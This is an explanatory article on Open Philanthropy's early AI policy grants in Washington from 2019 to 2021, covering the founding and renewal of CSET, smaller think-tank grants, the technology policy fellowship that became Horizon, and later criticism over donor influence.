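# Open Philanthropy's early AI policy grants in Washington, 2019 to 2021

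## The $55 million grant that founded CSET

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was an early and large funder of AI policy work in Washington. In January 2019 it made its largest grant of this kind, giving Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant twice in 2021. From 2019 to 2021 it also made smaller grants to other think tanks, individual researchers and policy fellows. These grants all supported AI governance, meaning the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how AI affects society.

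### The donors and their reasoning

The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple give through a foundation, Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that the foundation has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy supplied the staff. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Because of this arrangement, Open Philanthropy writes that it "recommended" a grant, while Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists the same award among the foundation's own.

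Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It considered itself an effective altruist organisation, according to *Important But Neglected*, a March 2019 Inside Philanthropy article based on an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, the analyst who investigated the CSET grant. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, their neglect by other funders and their tractability, or the chance that money would make a difference. AI did well on the first two, but he was unsure of its tractability when Open Philanthropy took up the subject and was still unsure in 2019.

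Open Philanthropy funded CSET partly because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in deciding what to do now. On that view, even a small chance of averting a catastrophe that would affect many generations can be worth a great deal of money. The other reason was hits-based giving, which means funding projects that will often fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for the failures. Muehlhauser told Inside Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy would back work with quite a small chance of doing good, so long as the good would be large enough. One failed grant is weak evidence against a funder who works this way, which also makes any single grant hard to evaluate.

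The large outcome Open Philanthropy had in mind was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, set out this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and announced that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority that year. Readers tended to take the phrase for something milder, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. On those charts, the change after the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the changes from the Black Death and both world wars. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and acknowledged that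 many people would dispute this.

By March 2019 Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to work on AI, so the CSET grant made up about half of everything it had spent on the subject. It was also the largest grant Open Philanthropy had made for any purpose, according to Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, a podcast interview with one of CSET's founders. (The podcast comes from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which disclosed that it took money from the same donor.)

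### The shortage of AI advice in Washington

A Washington think tank employs researchers to study policy questions and tries to get their answers to policymakers, over whom it has no authority. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, described the routine to Wiblin and Harris. A research project runs for several months and ends in a long report, with a shorter version such as an opinion article. The new report gives staff a good reason to ask officials for a meeting. Staff also answer specific questions from agencies at short notice.

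Toner expected most of CSET's value to come from having time, not from brilliant new ideas. Officials who can change a rule rarely have time to work out which change to make, so a think tank can help by giving them very concrete proposals, such as specific amendments to the H-1B work visa process instead of a general plea to attract foreign talent.

Little such analysis of AI was available in 2018. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had noticed a lot of demand in Washington for advice on AI policy over the previous couple of years. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, said in Georgetown University's launch announcement that demand for such analysis had grown much faster than supply. Toner said officials found it hard to tell good analysis of a technical subject from cliché, and that very few people understood both machine learning and the daily worries of an under-secretary of defence.

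All three worked for the funder or the grantee and had reason to find a gap. Still, Congress created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, a sign of demand from outside their circle, and Georgetown could describe CSET, which had barely opened, as the largest centre in the United States on AI and policy. Toner recalled much later, in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, that people reacted to the plan for a whole organisation on technology and security by asking whether she meant four people. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an established Washington think tank, was already publishing on military technology, and Oxford had a Center for the Governance of AI. CSET (2026) makes a narrower claim for itself, that it was the first think tank in Washington to work only on security and emerging technology.

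### The terms and the team

According to Open Philanthropy's public grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the $55 million was to last five years, or about $11 million a year. Georgetown and Open Philanthropy announced the grant on 28 February 2019, the same day Muehlhauser (2019) published a short notice, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.

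CSET would begin with the security side of AI and might later move on to other technologies. Toner expected the AI focus to last at least a couple of years. The founders had considered biotechnology but decided against it because they thought the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins already did excellent work there. Quantum computing was a possible later subject, and CSET could change its focus if interest in AI faded, as Toner thought it had for blockchain. Open Philanthropy's interest was more firmly tied to AI. It funded CSET from its budget for risks from advanced AI, and it singled out the work on AI and security in both renewals.

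CSET's goals were to assess developments in key technologies worldwide, especially in countries that American policymakers watch; to offer practical options in reports and briefings; and to prepare staff, students and faculty for important policy jobs. Open Philanthropy listed these under the heading "Goals and plans for follow-up" but published no follow-up plan, measures of success or review date.

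According to Muehlhauser, the centre was Matheny's idea. Matheny had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and held a seat on the new AI commission. He also had a background effective altruists would recognise, having worked for years in global health and helped found New Harvest, which promotes meat grown from cells. Open Philanthropy considered this combination unique. It checked his standing in private conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy.

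Most of the senior people around him came from the same security world:

| Founding member | Role at CSET | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | IARPA; Department of Homeland Security; Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | Chief analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source arm |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and plans | Open Philanthropy; research on Chinese AI in Beijing |
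| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | Consultant to defence and civilian agencies |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft at Georgetown |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | Former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Cyber policy at the Pentagon; Harvard |

Toner was the exception, having never worked in the US government. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised officials and grantmakers on AI, and had then spent nine months in Beijing.

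The founders split the research staff into analysts, who led the projects, and a team of data scientists, who gathered material for them from published papers, investment records, job postings and CVs. Toner described the approach as a hypothesis that open data might hold a good deal that the intelligence agencies had missed because it was open.

### Why better advice was supposed to help

In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy predicted that if AI research kept moving quickly, people would ask governments to act on it more and more often. Large government funding decisions or regulation could then greatly change both the benefits and the risks of AI, but the effect would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. A funder who accepts this has little reason to campaign for a particular law, and more reason to pay for people who will be in place and well informed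 when the details come up.

Open Philanthropy thought that people in national security and foreign policy, including the officials CSET would advise, paid too much attention to technological superiority, as though a country with better technology were automatically safer. It took this view from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who had argued it in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for CNAS. Open Philanthropy had already paid for outreach about the report before citing it.

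Danzig accepted that the American military had good reasons to want an edge. But he objected that although an edge deters attacks, it does nothing to prevent accidents. New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact in ways their designers did not plan. Rivals also soon acquire them, and often take less care over safety or have less money for it. Each advance therefore creates more chances for something to go wrong, including in places the United States does not control. Inside Philanthropy quotes him comparing this to loading more and more bullets into more and more revolvers, all pointed at humanity.

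Besides accidents and sabotage, Danzig worried about what he called emergent effects, which appear only when the parts of a system interact. His example was the First World War, which he thought emerged from the way countries had adapted to new technology. For AI, Open Philanthropy had in mind arms races, and crises in which one side strikes first because it fears losing its weapons if it waits.

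If accidents and emergent effects are among the gravest risks of advanced AI, and a single-minded pursuit of superiority makes them worse, then CSET would make the world safer by helping officials understand this.

The argument depends most on that last step, which has the least support. Open Philanthropy offered no evidence that advice from a think tank changes how security officials weigh the risk of accidents against advantage. Toner gave two historical examples. One was RAND, the research organisation whose analysts developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence early in the Cold War. The other, which she called grandiose, was Robert Kennedy's influence during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when he seems to have thought harder about civilians than others in the room did. The examples make the step plausible, but both are famous successes, and a list of think tanks that changed nothing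 would be much longer.

Danzig was more pessimistic than his readers at Open Philanthropy. He saw no way to eliminate the risks or even to stop them growing, and doubted that keeping humans "in the loop" would help much. He recommended planning for accidents, designing systems that fail gracefully and, hardest of all, working with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties. A think tank in Washington can press for all of that, but mostly only one side listens to it. CSET also chose many of its topics by listening to officials, whose questions in 2019 were largely about competition with China. Some of the questions it set out to answer therefore came from the outlook that Open Philanthropy hoped to correct.

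### Four reservations

Open Philanthropy published its doubts alongside its reasons for making the grant. The first was that the grant might be premature. Advanced AI was still speculative and poorly understood, so there might not yet be any useful advice to give.

The second doubt was that a think tank drawing attention to AI and security could bring on heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, which might do damage if it came too early. This sign uncertainty (not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm) applied to Muehlhauser's whole programme. Open Philanthropy answered that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. It was relying on its judgement of the people involved, without a safeguard to back it up.

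Another reservation was the grant's dependence on Matheny. His leadership was a substantial part of the case for it, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to "reconsider" its support if he left. The fourth reservation was that new organisations in general run into trouble, much of it unforeseen.

Others gave Matheny just as much weight in judging CSET. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended CSET to its members mainly because of the organisation's strength and above all the abilities of its founding director, according to the charity's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Founders Pledge also relied on research by current and former Open Philanthropy staff, so its endorsement adds little independent support. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, went further in a 2025 conversation with Toner, offering the theory that CSET exists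 only because funders trusted Matheny enough to take up a subject they would otherwise have ignored.

Outsiders could check only this one of the four reservations, because in it Open Philanthropy named a specific event and said what it would do if that event happened.

### Matheny leaves and the money grows

In January 2021, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in general support, and its grant page still described CSET as the think tank that Matheny led. On 8 March, a little over two years after the founding grant, CSET announced on Twitter that he was joining the Biden White House, as Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported. He took posts at both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Murdick, the head of data science, became interim director, according to FedScoop.

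In August 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million over three years. That was about $13 million a year, more than the founding grant provided annually, and the founding grant still had more than two years to run.

Open Philanthropy did not explain why. Its page for the August grant is a few sentences long and describes CSET in almost the same words as in January, but without the sentence about Matheny. It does not mention his departure, Murdick, or the promise to reconsider. CSET came closest to giving a reason when it called the money a vote of confidence from its main funder in both its work and its policy outcomes.

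Continuing to fund CSET after Matheny left was defensible. Murdick belonged to the founding team, and by then CSET had two years of published work on which a funder could judge it without Matheny. One of the three goals was to prepare people for important government posts, so Matheny's move could count as a success as well as a loss. Muehlhauser investigated all three grants and may well have weighed these points. The public record does not show whether he did, so readers cannot tell how much the reservation ever constrained the decision.

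### CSET's size and funders by August 2021

CSET was an established organisation by the time its grant was renewed. According to the timeline in CSET at Three, it published its first papers in September 2019 and had given its 200th briefing to policymakers by May 2020. In August 2021 it said it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. The White House, the AI commission, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service had all cited its research. Former staff worked at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Critics later described this movement of staff into government as a conflict of interest.

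These figures show that CSET was productive and that people in government read its work, but not that it changed any decisions. Founders Pledge looked for evidence that it had and published one case, the ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense issued in early 2020. CSET researchers had joined the workshops where officials drafted the principles, and the supporting documents list two CSET members as consultants. Founders Pledge took this as some evidence of CSET's reputation, but said it had found no thorough analysis of what CSET contributed or whether the principles did any good.

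CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding. In 2021 it thanked three other donors: the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown itself. Hewlett had awarded a two-year, $2 million grant in November 2019 for a programme on AI and cybersecurity, according to its *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program*.

Sources differ on how much that funder gave. CSET (2021) announced on 25 August that an enhanced grant agreement had increased its funding by $42 million, to more than $100 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives a lower total.

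| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, grant pages | $55m in January 2019, $8m in January 2021, $38.92m in August 2021 | $101.92m |
| CSET, August 2021 | Total funds for 2019 to 2025, after an increase of $42m | More than $100m |
| Washington Examiner, April 2026 | Money from Open Philanthropy, 2019 to 2021 | $97m |

The newspaper's $97 million may be the sum of the founding $55 million and the $42 million that CSET announced. If so, it probably leaves out some or all of the $8 million from January 2021. CSET put the August increase at $42 million, but the grant page lists $38.92 million, and none of the three sources accounts for the difference of about $3 million.

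## The smaller grants and the reasoning behind them

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated all three CSET grants, also chose most of the smaller ones. He had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of very advanced AI. According to his Open Philanthropy staff biography, he joined the funder in 2015 as a research analyst, covering subjects including forecasting and animal consciousness.

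### Muehlhauser's programme

Muehlhauser later led AI governance, one of the two halves of Open Philanthropy's work on AI. The other half funded technical research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers want even when the systems are much more capable than the designers.

The public record for 2019 to 2021 shows almost nobody working under Muehlhauser. Wherever Open Philanthropy names an investigator for one of the smaller Washington grants, it names only him. He thanked one person, Nathan Calvin, for help with researching and drafting part of a blog post, and an outside team helped run the fellowship he started in 2021. Colleagues may have done more than the record shows, but Muehlhauser wrote that spending on governance rose and fell with the staff time available. The choice of grants seems to have depended heavily on his judgement.

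He explained that judgement in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), which opens with a success from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on what might happen to its 27,000 nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter then helped draft the senators' bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

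Muehlhauser offered the Nunn-Lugar case only to show that governing a technology can have very large effects, and denied that it made arms control for AI urgent. Nunn and Lugar knew they wanted to keep Soviet weapons out of the wrong hands, but Muehlhauser often could not tell whether an AI policy would help even if it succeeded, which made his job harder.

### The arithmetic of sign uncertainty

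An intermediate goal is a nearer-term aim that people pursue because it may improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Speeding up AI, another possible goal, might make politics less zero-sum by increasing economic growth, but it would leave society less time to develop and test safeguards. Muehlhauser said he encountered this uncertainty about whether a goal would help or do harm more often in governance than in technical alignment work.

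He illustrated the effect of a risk of harm with a hypothetical $1 million grant. Suppose the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the grant does 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm.

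If the chance of harm is *q*, the expected value is 100 × (0.4 − *q*). The first two rows below are Muehlhauser's, and the others extend his arithmetic.

| Chance of +100 units | Chance of −100 units | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 units | No amount of money buys a benefit |

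A funder committed to hits-based giving can therefore accept many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire. The example also assumes that any harm would be as large as the benefit. If the harm were twice as large, a 20% chance of it would be enough to wipe out the grant's value.

The calculation is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as Muehlhauser said, and the logic is sound, but it is hard to apply. Raising the chance of harm from 20% to 30% doubles the price of each unit of expected benefit, and nobody can estimate the long-run effect of an AI policy to within ten percentage points. Open Philanthropy was also still deciding how much expected benefit per dollar to require of its longtermist grants. The example explains why Muehlhauser avoided some goals, but he could not have used it to decide precisely which grants to make.

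### What the smaller grants bought

Muehlhauser settled on four kinds of work: researching how AI may develop and which goals would help, supporting the few goals he already thought sound, bringing capable people into the field, and training and advising governments and companies. He did not require grantees to share his interest in transformative AI, and most did not.

His list of governance grants includes only two from 2019, to CSET and 80,000 Hours, so the smaller Washington grants all date from 2020 and 2021. The amounts come from the two funders, except one, which comes from Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program*, a copy of the original notice.

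| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2020 | $30,751 | Exploratory research by Andrew Lohn on AI assurance | Open Philanthropy |
| WestExec | February 2020 | $540,000 | Report on how the Defense Department tests deep learning | Open Philanthropy |
| Wilson Center | February 2020 | $368,440 | AI policy seminars | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center | June 2020 | $496,540 | Additional seminars | Good Ventures |
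| Wilson Center | April 2021 | $291,214 | Pilot of a training programme | Longterm Wiki |
| CNAS | 2020 | $24,350 | Planning for AI governance projects | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | September 2021 | $101,187 | Working group on military AI | Good Ventures |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | September 2020 | $118,307 | Planning for projects on AI accidents | Good Ventures |

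These nine awards total about $2.1 million, or roughly a fiftieth of what CSET received by the end of 2021. The total leaves out some awards Muehlhauser listed without amounts, including a second one for Lohn and a set of scholarships in 2020.

Little of this money went to research on the long-run development of AI. Muehlhauser cited the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford as an example of a group doing such research. GovAI received $450,000 in 2020 for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*. A committee, rather than Muehlhauser, investigated that grant. CSET was the nearest equivalent in Washington, and Muehlhauser later counted its studies of semiconductor supply chains among the most informative research on the subject.

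Assurance, meaning good grounds for confidence that an AI system will behave safely and as intended, was the clearest case of a goal he thought sound. He wanted better methods for getting it and wider awareness of how hard it is to get. Lohn's planning grant at RAND paid for a look at the state of those methods. The much larger WestExec contract paid a Washington consultancy to write and distribute a report on the policy, process and funding behind the Defense Department's testing of deep learning, the technique that underlies most modern AI. Open Philanthropy does not usually publish its contracts but made an exception for this one, so it may have paid for other work that outsiders cannot see. It later gave $309,441 through Good Ventures to the National Academies for research on machine learning in safety-critical settings.

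Assurance would appeal to someone worried about sign uncertainty, because few people want a weapon that fails unpredictably. The risk of harm is smaller here, but better testing could still give the military the confidence to use deep learning sooner and more widely. Muehlhauser wrote that each piece of governance work he admired, including the Lohn and WestExec reports, had probably improved the odds by only a very small amount, and that there was usually some doubt about whether it had helped or harmed. At the end of 2020 he still had no concrete list of goals worth pursuing, because his views were changing too much.

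The Wilson Center, a nonpartisan policy forum, received the most money for advising officials. Open Philanthropy first gave it $400,000 in 2018 for in-depth seminars on AI policy, hoping to inform decisions in Washington and to find influential experts and strengthen their position. The audience included congressional and executive branch staff and some members of Congress. When Good Ventures renewed the grant in February 2020, it added that the seminars could draw policymakers' attention to AI policy. This is in tension with a concern Open Philanthropy had published with the CSET grant a year earlier, that more attention to AI might lead to premature regulation. The seminars grew into a training programme for congressional staff and other policymakers, and Good Ventures gave it another $2 million in January 2022.

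The grants to CNAS and CSIS were smaller and more exploratory. Open Philanthropy funded CSIS to look for possible projects on AI accidents during technological competition, and gave a Stanford centre $67,000 to do the same. The 2021 working group at CNAS brought together experts from the United States, Europe, Russia and China to work on confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to avoid miscalculation and conflict. It was one of the few Washington grants to include people from the other side of the rivalry Danzig had written about.

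Planning grants let a funder test an organisation cheaply before making a larger commitment. CNAS received about $242,000 in its three awards of 2020 and 2021. In July 2022, Good Ventures awarded it more than $5.1 million over three years. The early grants were therefore more important to their recipients than their size suggests.

### The fellowship that became Horizon

Muehlhauser's largest investment in people, apart from CSET, was the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. It opened to applicants in 2021, with a deadline of 15 September, and covered biosecurity as well as AI. Fellows could work in the executive branch, in Congress or at a think tank. Open Philanthropy expected most of them to have no policy experience, so the programme began with training.

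Fellows bound for think tanks and the executive branch would train part-time for eight weeks, about seven hours a week, while keeping their jobs or university places. They then had two months to find a host, with interview coaching and introductions to hiring managers. Anyone who did not find one left the programme. Congressional fellows trained full-time in Washington for three weeks and then had three more weeks to find an office. Placements initially lasted six months for junior fellows at think tanks and a year for the other fellows, and all could renew once. Open Philanthropy would pay some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation. Critics attacked this arrangement in 2023.

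Muehlhauser's team modelled the fellowship on TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and expected fellows to have much the same experience. The main difference was in selection. Besides an aptitude for policy and some relevant expertise, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021) asked for "sufficient alignment" with the funder's longtermist interests and priorities. The organisers cared more about personality and communication than about knowledge of government, which they thought they could teach.

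In an online question session, *AMA* (August 2021), the organisers said much of the programme's value would come from moving fellows into careers that included time in the US government. They would also count it a success if a fellow decided against government and took a better understanding of Washington to a technology company or an effective altruist organisation. They were unsure whether they could run the programme again, mainly because it took so much time and they might not have the staff and contractors for it.

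In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to the first class of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including the costs of running the programme. Ten of the hosts on its list of placements were think tanks or other nonprofits, among them CSET, CSIS and the Brookings Institution. Three fellows went to executive agencies and two to the Senate. All 15 finalists found a place, according to *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's notice for the second round. That round offered $70,000 to junior fellows and $105,000 to the rest.

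The fellowship had grown out of CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, a member of the think tank's launch team, helped to recruit its staff in 2019 and kept meeting people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy agreed to house a trial because he had no nonprofit of his own. In 2022, after one cycle, the project became an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy gave it launch grants, and Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year on its own.

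Zwetsloot said the relationship had been hands-off from the start and that he ran the project independently. He may well have run it day to day, but in 2021 Muehlhauser was the fellowship's programme officer and was responsible for its vision and decisions, and applicants knew that their agreement with the funder's priorities would count.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that all the fellows who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service, a good early result by the programme's own standard. But Horizon chose people who wanted such careers, and some would have gone to Washington without it. Nobody has published a comparison with the applicants it turned down.

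### Three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser gave fellow effective altruists a franker account of his difficulties in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, which he published in July 2021 as his own view and not Open Philanthropy's. He wrote that the funder had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good governance grants to spend money as fast as it wanted, and he blamed three bottlenecks.

Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism, and even fewer of them had the skills for AI policy. He estimated that there were a few thousand committed longtermists worldwide. Most of the governance money had gone to people who, as far as he knew, did not share the view and might never have heard of it.

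That would have mattered less if he had known what to ask them to do. But he did not know which intermediate goals were worth funding, or even which would do more good than harm. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing the question with other veterans of the field, who disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought they might agree less than they had a few years earlier.

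Research could in principle supply the missing clarity, but few researchers thought in longtermist terms, and it was hard to design a useful project on these questions for those who did not. This was the last of the bottlenecks, each of which made the others harder to fix.

He therefore advised people who did not yet know which policies to push to build skills and credibility, so that they could act when the answer became clearer. He had in mind an "AI crunch time" when officials and companies would make the most important decisions. He guessed that if such a period came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, and that national security officials in the United States and China would be among those deciding. The fellowship makes most sense as preparation for the period he forecast.

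One reader of the post, who had worked on long-term decision-making in government, disputed the second bottleneck in the comments. Muehlhauser had warned that several people had tried to work out good intermediate goals without much success, but the reader thought almost nobody had tried. The reader argued that a serious attempt would have produced things like lists of plausible goals, scenario plans or tabletop exercises, and there were very few of these. Staff at several organisations, including CSET and GovAI, had told the reader that nobody was doing such work. The reader did not think the work seemed especially hard either, and gave as one sensible goal making sure that the people with influence over AI were well equipped to make decisions when the time came. In the reader's view, this goal led to specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when the military buys AI.

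Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of such work had been done over the years, but much of it was private, and it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. There was no consensus even on the goal of making government better informed about AI, since some doubted that it would make much difference.

The reader welcomed the news but wanted more of the work made public, which was a fair request. Outsiders cannot judge private research, and the researchers miss criticism that might have made it more persuasive. Muehlhauser's last point is also awkward for his own programme. The main purpose of CSET and the Wilson Center seminars was to make government better informed, so by mid-2021 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $60 million on a goal that experienced people in its own field did not agree was important, and it was about to renew CSET's funding.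 Muehlhauser did say that the funder could act without expert consensus if it had enough clarity of its own, but his post was mostly about how little clarity there was.

### Research or advocacy

A different objection came in 2025 from the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had stopped work after Open Philanthropy and other funders turned it down. He counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and thought the ratio should be reversed, because good proposals were stalling for lack of people to draft and promote them. He also looked up the careers of grantmakers at five large AI safety funders and found essentially nobody who had made grants at a conventional foundation. He argued that without that experience or written scoring rules, they were likely to favour the research they knew best.

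He had an obvious stake, and his survey covered the staff of 2025, but the description fits the early programme fairly well. Muehlhauser had a research background, and the smaller grants paid for reports, seminars and training, with very little campaigning for particular laws.

Open Philanthropy leaders Berger and Oehlsen made the case for that choice the same year in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, though not in reply to him. They recalled that there had been few obvious ways to improve the outcome when the field was young, so the funder had backed research, new institutions and training, and had left grantees free to disagree with it and with one another. For 2019 to 2021 this is the stronger argument, because advocacy requires a proposal to promote, and a campaign for a law that might do harm scores badly in Muehlhauser's arithmetic. By 2025 there were many more proposals, which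 made the critic's case stronger.

His complaint about procedure applies more directly to the early grants. Traditional foundations, he said, publish their criteria and score each application against them, which makes it harder for a grantmaker to favour what is merely familiar. A manager at another AI safety fund answered that cost-effectiveness is so hard to estimate in this field that funders mostly have to rely on their best guesses. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would game published targets. Both difficulties are real, but Muehlhauser could still have recorded his rough odds of benefit and harm for each grant and checked them a few years later. If he did, Open Philanthropy has not published the results.

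## Criticism over donor influence and conflicts of interest

Muehlhauser's peers doubted that anyone knew which AI policies to support. Outsiders, most of whom wrote in 2023 or later, objected that one couple's fortune was being used to place people with a particular view of AI in the offices that would write the rules.

### Little criticism at the time

Press coverage of CSET's opening was mostly descriptive. The Washington Post report *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (Anderson, 2019) covered the centre's plans and named Moskovitz and Tuna as the main donors behind the grant.

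WestExec drew much harsher criticism, though not because of Open Philanthropy, which Guyer's (2020) article in The American Prospect does not mention. Guyer described how former Obama officials had built the consultancy on their government contacts and might soon return to office under Joe Biden. The firm would not release its client list. Mandy Smithberger of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained to Guyer that the law does not require such consultants to register as lobbyists.

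A year later The Intercept (2021) counted more than 15 WestExec consultants who had moved into the new administration. It named Open Philanthropy once, alongside Facebook, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, in a list of clients advised by Avril Haines, who was by then director of national intelligence. The subjects Haines had declared included the Defense Department's testing of machine learning, which was also the subject of Open Philanthropy's contract with WestExec. The Intercept's complaint was about WestExec and its corporate clients, but Haines was an early published case of an adviser with a link to Open Philanthropy's money taking a senior government post, which is what critics later objected to.

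One of the few outsiders who went through CSET's publications in these years was a pseudonymous reviewer who wrote an annual guide to AI safety organisations for effective altruist donors. Each year from 2019 to 2021, the reviewer assumed that CSET already had enough money. In the 2021 guide, the reviewer wrote that CSET had good connections in government, especially among Democrats, that most of its hires seemed to be politics people rather than effective altruists, and that it worked mainly on near-term AI issues. The reviewer offered these more as observations than complaints, and critics two years later said nearly the opposite about CSET's focus.

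The grants drew little criticism at first, probably mainly because few people outside the field cared who advised Washington on AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The lack of early criticism is therefore only weak evidence that the grants were unobjectionable.

### Hidden influence

In October 2023, while senators were negotiating over AI legislation, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute. The three senators who led on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two fellows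 at a closed Senate forum on AI.

Tim Stretton, who worked at the same watchdog group as Smithberger, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests or draft laws that might benefit those funders. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using an apparently separate foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign policy experts.

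Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had taken no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation. Both pointed out that other groups also pay for congressional technology fellows.

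The reply about screening may be accurate for Horizon in 2023, but it does not describe the original programme well, because in 2021 applicants had to agree with the funder's longtermist priorities to be selected. Consultants may have read the applications, but they were applying the funder's criterion. Politico found a document from August 2022 with softer wording, under which the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, but also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Horizon's own page later omitted this language.

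Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from its first funder. A partial answer came in autumn 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon told the newspaper that host offices decide what fellows work on, and some fellows had published essays arguing against the apocalyptic view of AI. These facts make it hard to describe the fellows as a disciplined bloc, but they do not address Skaggs's point that people dealing with a fellow should know who pays that fellow.

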